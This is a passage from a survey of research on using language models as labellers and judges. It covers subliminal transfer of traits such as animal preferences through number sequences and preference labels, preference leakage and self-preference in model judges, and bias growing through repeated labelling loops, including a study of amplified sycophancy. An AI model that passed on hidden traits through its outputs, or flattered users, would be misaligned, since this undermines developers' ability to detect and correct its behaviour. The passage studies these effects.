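| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
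| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared starting model, but it was far weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

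Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies with which the teacher started its lists. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The teacher's preference for an animal had changed how often it used certain numbers, and in Pythia that change alone could transfer much of the trait.

Transfer between models was more common with soft labels, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The trait was partly visible in these probabilities, because the teacher gave animal words a higher chance of appearing. In a test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

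### Traits carried only by a judge's choices

A preference label contains much less information than the text or full set of probabilities that the teacher supplied in the experiments above. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether it is still enough to pass on a bias. A neutral student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The team calculated how much more likely each sequence was under this instruction than under a neutral one, then marked the sequence with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

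They used direct preference optimization to train one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. They then asked both students for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions. The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second on 96% of the questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. With no transfer, the figure would be about 50%.

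When the judge worked more like an ordinary one, choosing between two sequences in reply to a prompt, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas. The reversed labels therefore usually produced the stronger preference for the target animal. The first method subtracted the neutral judge's scores, which removed nearly everything that influences a judge except the trait. Developers who collect preference labels do not normally subtract a neutral judge's scores.

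*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) kept those other influences. Its student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers in groups of eight. A judge scored each list, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely. For each comparison, the researchers trained two students, each with a judge that preferred a different animal, such as elephants or tigers.

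For a single small training step, they show that the students' preferences move apart by roughly

η × Σ d(c) × k(c)

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the lists c. The term d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list. The term k(c) measures how much more likely the student would be to write that list if its own preference shifted toward elephants. The trait passes on if the elephant judge tends to favour lists that an elephant-loving student would write. With invented words, judges favoured lists that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they differed in whether they favoured larger or smaller ones.

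The students' preferences shifted reliably in the judge's direction in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In two of these combinations, the researchers also tried giving both students the average of the two judges' scores. The shift disappeared, although training changed the students just as much overall. This is good evidence that the difference between the judges caused the shift.

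The effects were small. They typically changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi also tried judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of 12 combinations showed a reliable shift at the end of training, but two of those shifts were away from the judge's trait. The students' choices between descriptions of themselves moved toward the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

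These judges scored each list by the log probability that they would have written it themselves. A written grade from 1 to 10 reveals less about a judge's own habits, and the experiment doesn't show whether such grades would pass on the trait.

Transfer also seemed to depend on the judge and student being the same model. Kim and Choi detected none with judges from the other model family, or with judges of eight billion parameters from either family. Those judges' preferred animal still affected their scores, but for different lists, which had little connection with the student's own preferences. Tang and colleagues' soft labels did produce transfer between different models, perhaps because a probability for every token carries far more information than one score for a whole list. Developers who use only scores or choices may reduce this kind of transfer by using a judge unrelated to the student,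 but this would not prevent a visible bias, such as a preference for longer responses, from reaching the student.

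## What goes wrong when model labels are the test?

Developers often test a classifier on labels from the same model that labelled its training data, so the test measures how well the classifier copies that model. For example, the annotator in the section on measurement finds only 20% of the posts that people call hateful. A classifier that copies it perfectly scores 100% on the annotator's labels but misses the same 80% of hateful posts.

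A better student would score lower on this test. If 920 of 10,000 posts are hateful, the annotator misses 736 of them and wrongly flags about 91 harmless ones. A student that labelled every post as people do would disagree with the annotator on all of these posts, so its measured accuracy would be about 92% and its F1 score for the "hateful" label would be only 0.31.

Many test sets are partly circular because models produced some of the labels used to test other models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set of 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat a model judge's output as the truth or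 apply only rough corrections.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge's labels can put models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Every model in the test is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. A model loses a point each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes and gains one each time it repeats a mistake. If its true accuracy is b, its measured score is

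0.84 + (1 − b)

A model with a true accuracy of 88% therefore scores 96%, and one with a true accuracy of 94% scores 90%.

Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, but the distortion can still be large. Dorner and colleagues graded the top ten models on the MMLU test using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, and the ranking changed substantially.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still distort comparisons between models. If its marks agree with the truth 85% of the time, its errors could raise one model's score by 15 points and lower another's by 15, enough to hide a real difference of 30 points. This is the worst case, but the best models often differ by only a few points. High agreement isn't always necessary for ranking models, either. In a simulation, a judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, kept the MMLU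 ranking almost intact because its errors lowered every model's score without favouring any of them.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a less direct kind of circularity, in which one model writes a student model's training data and a related model later judges the student. The writer and judge can be the same model, one can inherit from the other by training on it or its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

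The main experiment used the same model in both roles:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. The team trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of responses. They avoided instruction-tuned models because these might already have learned from other models' outputs.
3. Pairs of students built on the same base model answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The models that had written the training data judged which answers were better.

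The table shows how two judges compared the same answers from two Mistral students on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, so the two named different winners. To calculate the preference leakage score, Li and colleagues take each student's win rate from its own teacher, subtract the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and divide by that average. They then average the results for the two students:

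½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = 18.4%

The score is a relative difference, but when the students are nearly equal, it is close to the percentage-point gap between the judges, which is 18.3 here.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% and 1.7%. Gemini was in both of the high-scoring pairs, but it can't explain all of the effect, because when the team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Claude scored 10.4% and 11.7%.

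The score doesn't show which of two judges is biased, so three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini was the most biased toward its own students, and Llama the least, when measured against these people's majority votes.

The team compared the three relations using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the data's writer and the judge | Average leakage score |
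|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was largest when the same model wrote the training data and judged the student, but it was nearly as large with inheritance. In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's responses wrote the data for a new student, and the judge still favoured the new student. A developer who knew only which model wrote the data could miss the new student's link to the judge.

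The family results are harder to interpret because the different-series judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and may have judged less consistently. That would have moved their win rates closer to 50% and lowered the score even if they were equally biased.

These students learned from complete responses. When the related model supplied only preference labels for direct preference optimization, the score fell to 5.2%. Leakage from labels alone therefore appears much smaller, at least for this pair of models.

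The judges favoured their students' answers even though they did no better than about chance when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. A small BERT classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the responses carried traces of their teachers. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style lowered the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on programming and writing, where more than one answer can be good.

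The evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. A difference this small, across only three models, could have causes other than bias in the judge.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Concern about judges related to the models they evaluate grew out of earlier research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found self-preference in models judging news summaries and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own text.

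A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. But even a judge that picks its own answer over a better one isn't necessarily biased toward itself. If it couldn't answer a question correctly, it may also be unable to recognise the correct answer, and so may choose almost at random.

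Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by using only questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or worse than a reference answer. They find another model's answer that also lost to the reference, and calculate

(chance that the judge picks its own answer over the reference) − (chance that it picks the other model's answer over the reference)

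A replication of four earlier studies, including Panickssery and colleagues', used 37,448 pairs of answers. Subtracting the control left only 10.4% of the self-preference originally measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The effect of the control varied widely between models. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more than it chose other models'. On MMLU, the remaining self-preference rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The largest model's result comes from only 50 questions, but the trend suggests that self-preference may matter more in the strong models that developers tend to choose as judges.

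The original finding reversed on the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries. However, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, so this result depends on another model's judgment.

The control may also remove some real bias. If a judge favours answers from models that resemble it, the other models' answers may benefit too, and subtracting their rate then understates the bias.

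### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found evidence of such a bias. They measure how alike two models are on multiple-choice questions with a score they call CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates observed and chance agreement differently. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Averaged over questions, it is

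mean of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Two models with a₁ = a₂ = 0.8 would agree on about 65.3% of four-option questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike a count of the questions that both models get wrong.

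Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure the model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the other answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% compared with 41%).

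The pattern extended beyond models from the same family. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the team controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Shared errors could produce this result without any preference for familiar style. A judge with no answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

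Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. To show that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. If similarity is the cause, excluding the judge's own answers from a leaderboard won't make the leaderboard neutral. Finding a dissimilar judge may also become harder as models improve. Among the 130 models the team compared, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend.

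### Why a corrected judge saves so few human labels

Developers can correct a judge's average marks by having people grade a random sample (see the section on correction). Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human grading this method saves. Their theorem applies when the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's. Even if the judge grades unlimited answers, an unbiased estimate of the model's score needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge.

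An example shows why:

1. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that is no better makes at least 100 mistakes in marking them.
2. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its 100 mistakes are all false alarms. The 800 answers it marks right really are right, but only half of the 200 it marks wrong really are wrong.
3. Without the judge, the variance of a single score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With it, there is no uncertainty about the 800 answers, while the other 200 have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.
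4. The number of human labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance. The judge therefore reduces it to 0.05/0.09, or 56% of the original number.

If the model's error rate is e, the remaining variance is 2e × ¼ with the judge, compared with e(1 − e) without it. The ratio is 1/[2(1 − e)], which is always more than a half. In general, the fraction of human labels still needed is at least 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true scores. The proof covers the other ways the judge's mistakes could be distributed and shows that ρ² never exceeds a half.

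Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in how useful they are, depending on which answers they mislabel. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a judge that marks every answer right is correct 90% of the time, but its marks contain no information about which answers are wrong.

In tests on MMLU, the best possible saving was below half, and often much less, for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, a GPT-4 judge came close to the limit for some models but never passed it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its hard labels helped, but the saving still stayed below half for a model stronger than the judge.

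The limit has several exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter. A judge could be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong model grades a cheap, weak one. The theorem also assumes that people grade a random sample. If developers knew that the judge in the example never passed a wrong answer, they could have people check only the 200 answers it marked wrong. But they would need human labels to establish that the judge never did so, and might need more for each new model.

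### Search engines that rank and judge with the same model

Search research has long depended on relevance judgments, which are labels that record whether a document answers a query. People traditionally supplied these labels, and researchers used them to score each system's ranking, for example by the share of its top ten results that were relevant. Language models can now both rank the documents and supply the labels used to score the rankings.

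Suppose a search engine ranks documents by a model's relevance scores and returns the top ten. If the same model then judges the results, it will probably label all ten relevant, and the engine will score 100%. People might find only seven relevant. Another engine might return ten documents, eight of which people find relevant, but score only 70% because the model undervalues some of them, so the test would pick the worse engine. The first engine's developers would also see no room for improvement because its score is already perfect.

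Balog and colleagues (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, designed an experiment to look for this bias. They built rankers on progressively more capable language models and compared model judges' assessments with human ones, which they treated as the truth. They also degraded perfect rankings by different amounts to create a range of known quality. They used these rankings to test whether a judge overrates the model-based rankers and whether it can detect small differences between systems.

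The experiment also covers documents written with AI assistance. If the ranker and the judge both favour the style of such a document, the ranker could place it high and the judge could label it highly relevant. Checking whether these documents serve searchers better would require human labels for them.

### Where model judges hold up

The main argument for model judges is that they often agree with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Since people disagree this much, it would be unreasonable to expect a judge to match every person. Model judges can also reproduce broad rankings. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, and human votes on difficult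 prompts in LMArena.

These results support using judges to separate strong models from weak ones more than to rank close competitors. A rank correlation can be very high even if a few neighbouring models are in the wrong order, and Dorner and colleagues note that model judges did not consistently preserve the order of the best models on MT-Bench. Judges may also make fewer distinctions than their scales allow. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, but its scores separated only about three levels of human-rated quality.

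Another defence is to repeat an evaluation with different judges. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts that 16 models wrote after openings with no particular topic, such as "Let's break this down." GPT-OSS-120B labelled the texts by subject, although it had also written some of them. To check for bias, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 relabel 32,768 of the texts.

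All three labelling models agreed on 63% of the texts, and each pair agreed on 72% to 75%. The main findings still held whichever model's labels were used. More than half of the texts from the GPT-OSS models were about mathematics or programming, and the Llama models wrote the least about these subjects.

The findings held despite so much disagreement partly because the differences between models were large. In the full dataset, mathematics and programming made up about 52% of the GPT-OSS texts, compared with 23% for the next family, Qwen. A gap of two points would have been much less reliable. Many of the disagreements were also between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology, and these had little effect on the comparison.

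Changing the judge can reveal a bias that one judge has and another lacks, as it did for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but not an error that all the judges share. Kwon and Zou checked the labels against human judgment only by roughly inspecting about 200 of them. That may be enough for telling mathematics from literature, but it would be weak evidence for a disputed label such as "hateful".

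## Does the bias grow when labelling and training repeat?

A model trained on model-generated labels may later label the training data for its successor. If each model even slightly exaggerates the bias in the labels it learned from, the bias could grow with each round.

Researchers have studied two such loops. In a text loop, models write the text that later models learn from. In a labelling loop, the inputs stay real, such as comments that people posted, and models supply only the labels. Most research on model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on model output lose rare cases first and accuracy later, concerns text loops. A labelling loop can't lose rare comments, because people keep writing them, but the models can stop giving some of those comments the rare labels they deserve.

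### A toy model of repeated labelling

The following example is an illustration and does not describe any real system. Suppose 60% of people would call each joke in a large collection offensive. A model learns from their labels and labels a new batch of similar jokes, the next model learns from that batch, and so on. Each model multiplies the log-odds of the majority label, log(s/(1 − s)), by 1.5, where s is that label's share of the training data. Its share in the new batch is then

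s^1.5 / [s^1.5 + (1 − s)^1.5]

The table shows the share of "offensive" labels in the training data under four arrangements.

| Training labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's labels | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| All earlier labels, plus an equal-sized new batch each round | 62% | 64% | 66% | 67% | 73% | 100% |
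| Half from the latest model, half new human labels | 62% | 64% | 65% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Only the latest model's labels, sampled at their true rates | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% on average |

Keeping the old labels slows the growth of the bias but doesn't stop it, while adding new human labels limits how large the bias can get. If people supply half the labels, the training data settles at about 67% and the model's own labels at about 75%. If people supply only a fifth, the training data settles at about 88%.

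The factor of 1.5 is arbitrary. A model that gave every joke its most likely label would reach 100% in the first round.

### Rare labels can vanish by chance

Even the sampling loop in the last row can lose rare labels. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly and the next model learns only from a finite sample of its output. If 0.1% of items have a particular label, a sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of not including it. Once a sample leaves the label out, no later model can learn it.

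Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a loop always ends with only one value left, and that each value's chance of being the one left equals its original share. For the jokes, there is a 60% chance that every label would eventually be "offensive" and a 40% chance that every label would be "not offensive". The expected share of "offensive" labels stays at 60%, but any single run of the loop ends with no disagreement. With 1,000 labels per round, this would take more than a thousand rounds on average, so random loss matters mainly for rare labels. The proof requires only repeated sampling, so it applies to labels as well as text. It would not apply if new human labels were added, because they could bring lost labels back.

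Their language-model experiment is less clearly relevant to labelling. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it continue blocks of real text, and trained the next model on the continuations. After several rounds without the original data, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on real articles had risen by 20 to 28 points from 34. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for twice as long, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

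The models in this experiment generated text with beam search rather than sampling. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, much as an annotator does when it always gives its most likely label. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage would have occurred with sampling.

### Data feedback loops

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) is the study closest to a pure labelling loop. In each round, people label m new items and the latest model labels k others. A new model then trains on both sets and all the earlier data. The study tracks a measure of bias, such as the share of people in photographs whom the model labels as women.

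The result depends on the calibration error δ, the most by which a model's labels can be more biased than the labels it learned from. Suppose the training data settles at an excess bias of b. In the worst case, the model's own labels then have an excess of b + δ. They make up k/(m + k) of the new data, so

b = [k/(m + k)] × (b + δ)

which gives b = kδ/m. The excess bias of the model's labels is therefore

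b + δ = [(m + k)/m] × δ

If people supply half the new labels, the bias cannot exceed twice the error of a single round. If they supply a fifth, the limit is five times that error, and without new human labels there is no limit.

This guarantee assumes that the mix of inputs never changes, that the error doesn't grow as the dataset does, and that δ holds for any labels the loop might produce. The last assumption is demanding, and Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model, which can make it too low. In the toy model with half the labels from people, the first model exaggerates the majority by about 5 points, so this estimate would put the limit for model-generated labels at about 69.5%. Those labels actually reach 75%, because the exaggeration grows with the majority.

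The first experiment used a dataset of small images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which a classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

The bias stayed small even though the classifier always gave its most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to a tendency of classifiers that fit every training label, including the odd ones, to reproduce the proportions of labels in the training data, as sampling would. If two-thirds of a group of near-identical photographs have the label "nurse" and the rest "doctor", such a classifier may label about two-thirds of new ones "nurse".

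The second experiment, which used photographs of activities, was less stable. In activities where the labels mostly described women, such as cooking, women accounted for 70% of the original labels, 90% of the first model's labels and 97% of the model's labels after 16 rounds. Most of the increase occurred before any feedback. When people supplied half of the new labels instead of a fifth, the final figure was 95%. In activities where the labels mostly described men, the bias grew toward men, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

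In a third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, a larger rise than the formula predicted. But the share of toxic completions fell with beam search, from 14.5% to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the original data. The loop reinforced the first model's tendency to write less toxic text than people do.

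Training GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, kept the final number of quotation marks down to 0.8 even with beam search. But its perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so this stability would be of little use to a developer who needs accurate predictions.

### When each classifier learns only from the last one

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, removed human labels after the first round. Each later classifier learned only from labels produced by the one before it, while the images always came from the same generator. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds. The models also became less fair, and on one of the sets the gap in error rates between groups grew by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

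The results on photographs of faces are weaker evidence that repetition does harm. On one dataset, accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance within 10 rounds, but it had started at only 57%. On another, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the generator had misrepresented the original photographs.

The damage did not appear in tests against the previous classifier's labels, which showed nearly 100% accuracy and almost no difference between groups. Adding an equal amount of original data greatly improved the classifiers.

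Wyllie and colleagues also ran a version in which they trained each image generator on the previous one's pictures. The minority group eventually disappeared from one set of generated faces. The remaining faces came from the majority group, but most had the label that had been less common in the original data. Repeated training can therefore increase the majority's share for one attribute while reducing it for another.

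### Keeping old labels

Wyllie and colleagues replaced the training labels in every round, whereas Taori and Hashimoto added to them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch.

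Models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when new stories were added to the old ones. The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when each round replaced the stories with a larger set. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the original stories.

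Keeping old data was less effective for models that generated images of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

The paper's mathematical result is about a labelling loop. The inputs stay fixed, and each round's model supplies new numerical labels with random noise added. If E is the expected error after the first round, then after n rounds

error with replacement = nE

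error with accumulation = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive, which divides their noise by i and its squared effect by i².

The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it doesn't cover systematic bias. Suppose instead that each model adds 0.1 points to the quality scores it learned. If new labels replace the old ones each round, the bias reaches 1.0 after ten rounds. If labels accumulate, round i adds only 0.1/i, so the total is about 0.2 after ten rounds and 0.4 after a hundred. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing, but very slowly. Keeping old labels therefore protects well against random error but less well against bias.

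Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated all their stories by sampling, and left it to later research to test the effect of always choosing the most likely output. Even with sampling, models trained on replaced data deteriorated faster at a lower temperature, which favours likely words.

### Can a small share of model labels do harm?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* seems to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that a small proportion is enough.

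Much of the conflict comes from the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from round to round. Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stops falling as the dataset grows, which can happen in a single round. Their "synthetic data" also consists of ordinary inputs labelled by a wrong rule, so it closely resembles a biased annotator's labels. For a simple linear model with plenty of data,

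error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d the number of input features, n the number of labelled items, p the share with synthetic labels, and c² the average squared difference between the wrong rule and the right one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The student learns a weighted average of the two rules, which is off by p times the difference between them.

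The formula also implies that getting 1% of the labels from a biased annotator may matter little. If an annotator's quality scores are typically off by half a point, then c is 0.5. The student's lasting error is then typically 0.005 points if that annotator supplies 1% of the labels, and 0.25 points if it supplies half. Both errors count as collapse under the paper's definition, but few developers would notice the smaller one.

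Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse repeated rounds in which every model trains on a mix of new real data and the previous model's labels. Each round, the original annotator's contribution to the squared error is multiplied by p². With equal shares, it falls to a quarter of its previous value each round, and to about a thousandth of its original value after five. The bias never disappears in the toy model because every new model adds some of its own, whereas in their analysis only the first annotator has a systematic bias and later models add only random error. The repeated mixing still gave worse results than training on the real portion alone.

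### Language models trained on their own output

Repeated labelling and training can also pull labels toward what a model expected before it saw the data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares repeated self-training to experiments in which each person learns a language from the previous one. It cites a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repetition steadily amplifies models' initial biases if the models' learning is approximately Bayesian.

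Those biases need not favour the majority label. Suppose 60% of jokes in the training data are labelled offensive, and a model that samples its labels has a prior rate of 30%. If each round of labelling and retraining moves the share a tenth of the way toward 30%, it falls to 57%, 54%, 52% and then just under 50%, so after four rounds most jokes are labelled not offensive. Sampling keeps the labels stable only if the model has learned their rates accurately.

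Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models when each model is trained on text written by the previous one. They first gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy. In each round, they then trained a new copy of the initial model on the latest model's writing. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale after several rounds.

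Supervised training rarely amplified the traits. When the models wrote free-form documents, it did so in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification in chat responses was fragile, and one case disappeared when the researchers increased the starting examples from 24 to 26. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and when they grew, the text usually became repetitive or incoherent. The fading fits the Bayesian account, since each round restarted from a model without the trait.

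Preference training gave a different result. The researchers used direct preference optimization and always marked the latest model's response as better than the initial model's. Traits often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the previous model's weights, while coherence scores stayed fairly high. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model.

The formula for preference training suggests why. Suppose raters split 60/40 on a label and training multiplies the model's odds by 2.25, as in the earlier example. If every round starts from the latest model, the majority's share rises from 60% to 77%, 88%, 94% and 97% over four rounds, even though the raters' views never change. If every round starts from the original model, the share is 77% each time.

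Roe and colleagues asked only 12 questions per trait and had GPT-4o mini score the answers, so the scores are themselves model-generated labels. They also assumed that users prefer the newest model's response every time, but real users would not.

Biases against groups may behave differently from the traits in that study. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies and then tested on predicting people's occupations. The gap between how often they correctly identified men's and women's occupations reached about 14 to 20 points, depending on the method. In a control that used human-written text, it stayed between roughly 11 and 13. The gap generally widened before scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell much, so a developer who tracked only general ability could have missed it.

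### Models that label their own practice questions

Some recent training methods repeat labelling and training by design. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a real question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards responses that match it. The updated model then labels the next round. The aim is to improve the model without human answers.

Training a model on its own majority answers helps when the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A vote of fifteen responses picks the right answer about 79% of the time, and training on it usually makes the model more reliable. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong answer about 79% of the time, and training usually makes the error more common. *Tool Verification for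 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this worsening of errors as a self-reinforcing loop, and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) argues that earlier research overlooked how the labels deteriorate during training.

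An outside check can stop the loop from reinforcing common errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check responses and gives verified ones more weight in the vote, so a correct answer can win even if it is less common. This works for questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. No tool can establish whether a joke is offensive, so on such items the loop would still push the model toward its own most common answer.

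Labels can be filtered by how consistently the model gives the same answer, which needs no outside check. *RESTRAIN* (2025) treats every answer the model gives as a possible label, gives less weight to questions on which its answers vary, and penalises all the answers when even the most common one has few votes. This can stop weak majorities from becoming labels, but a mistake that the model makes consistently would still pass. In a labelling task, the filter could also give less weight to items on which people disagree, and so remove disagreement that the dataset should record.

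A year after the first of these methods appeared, researchers still had no formal account of when the labels can be trusted, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Evidence from deployed systems

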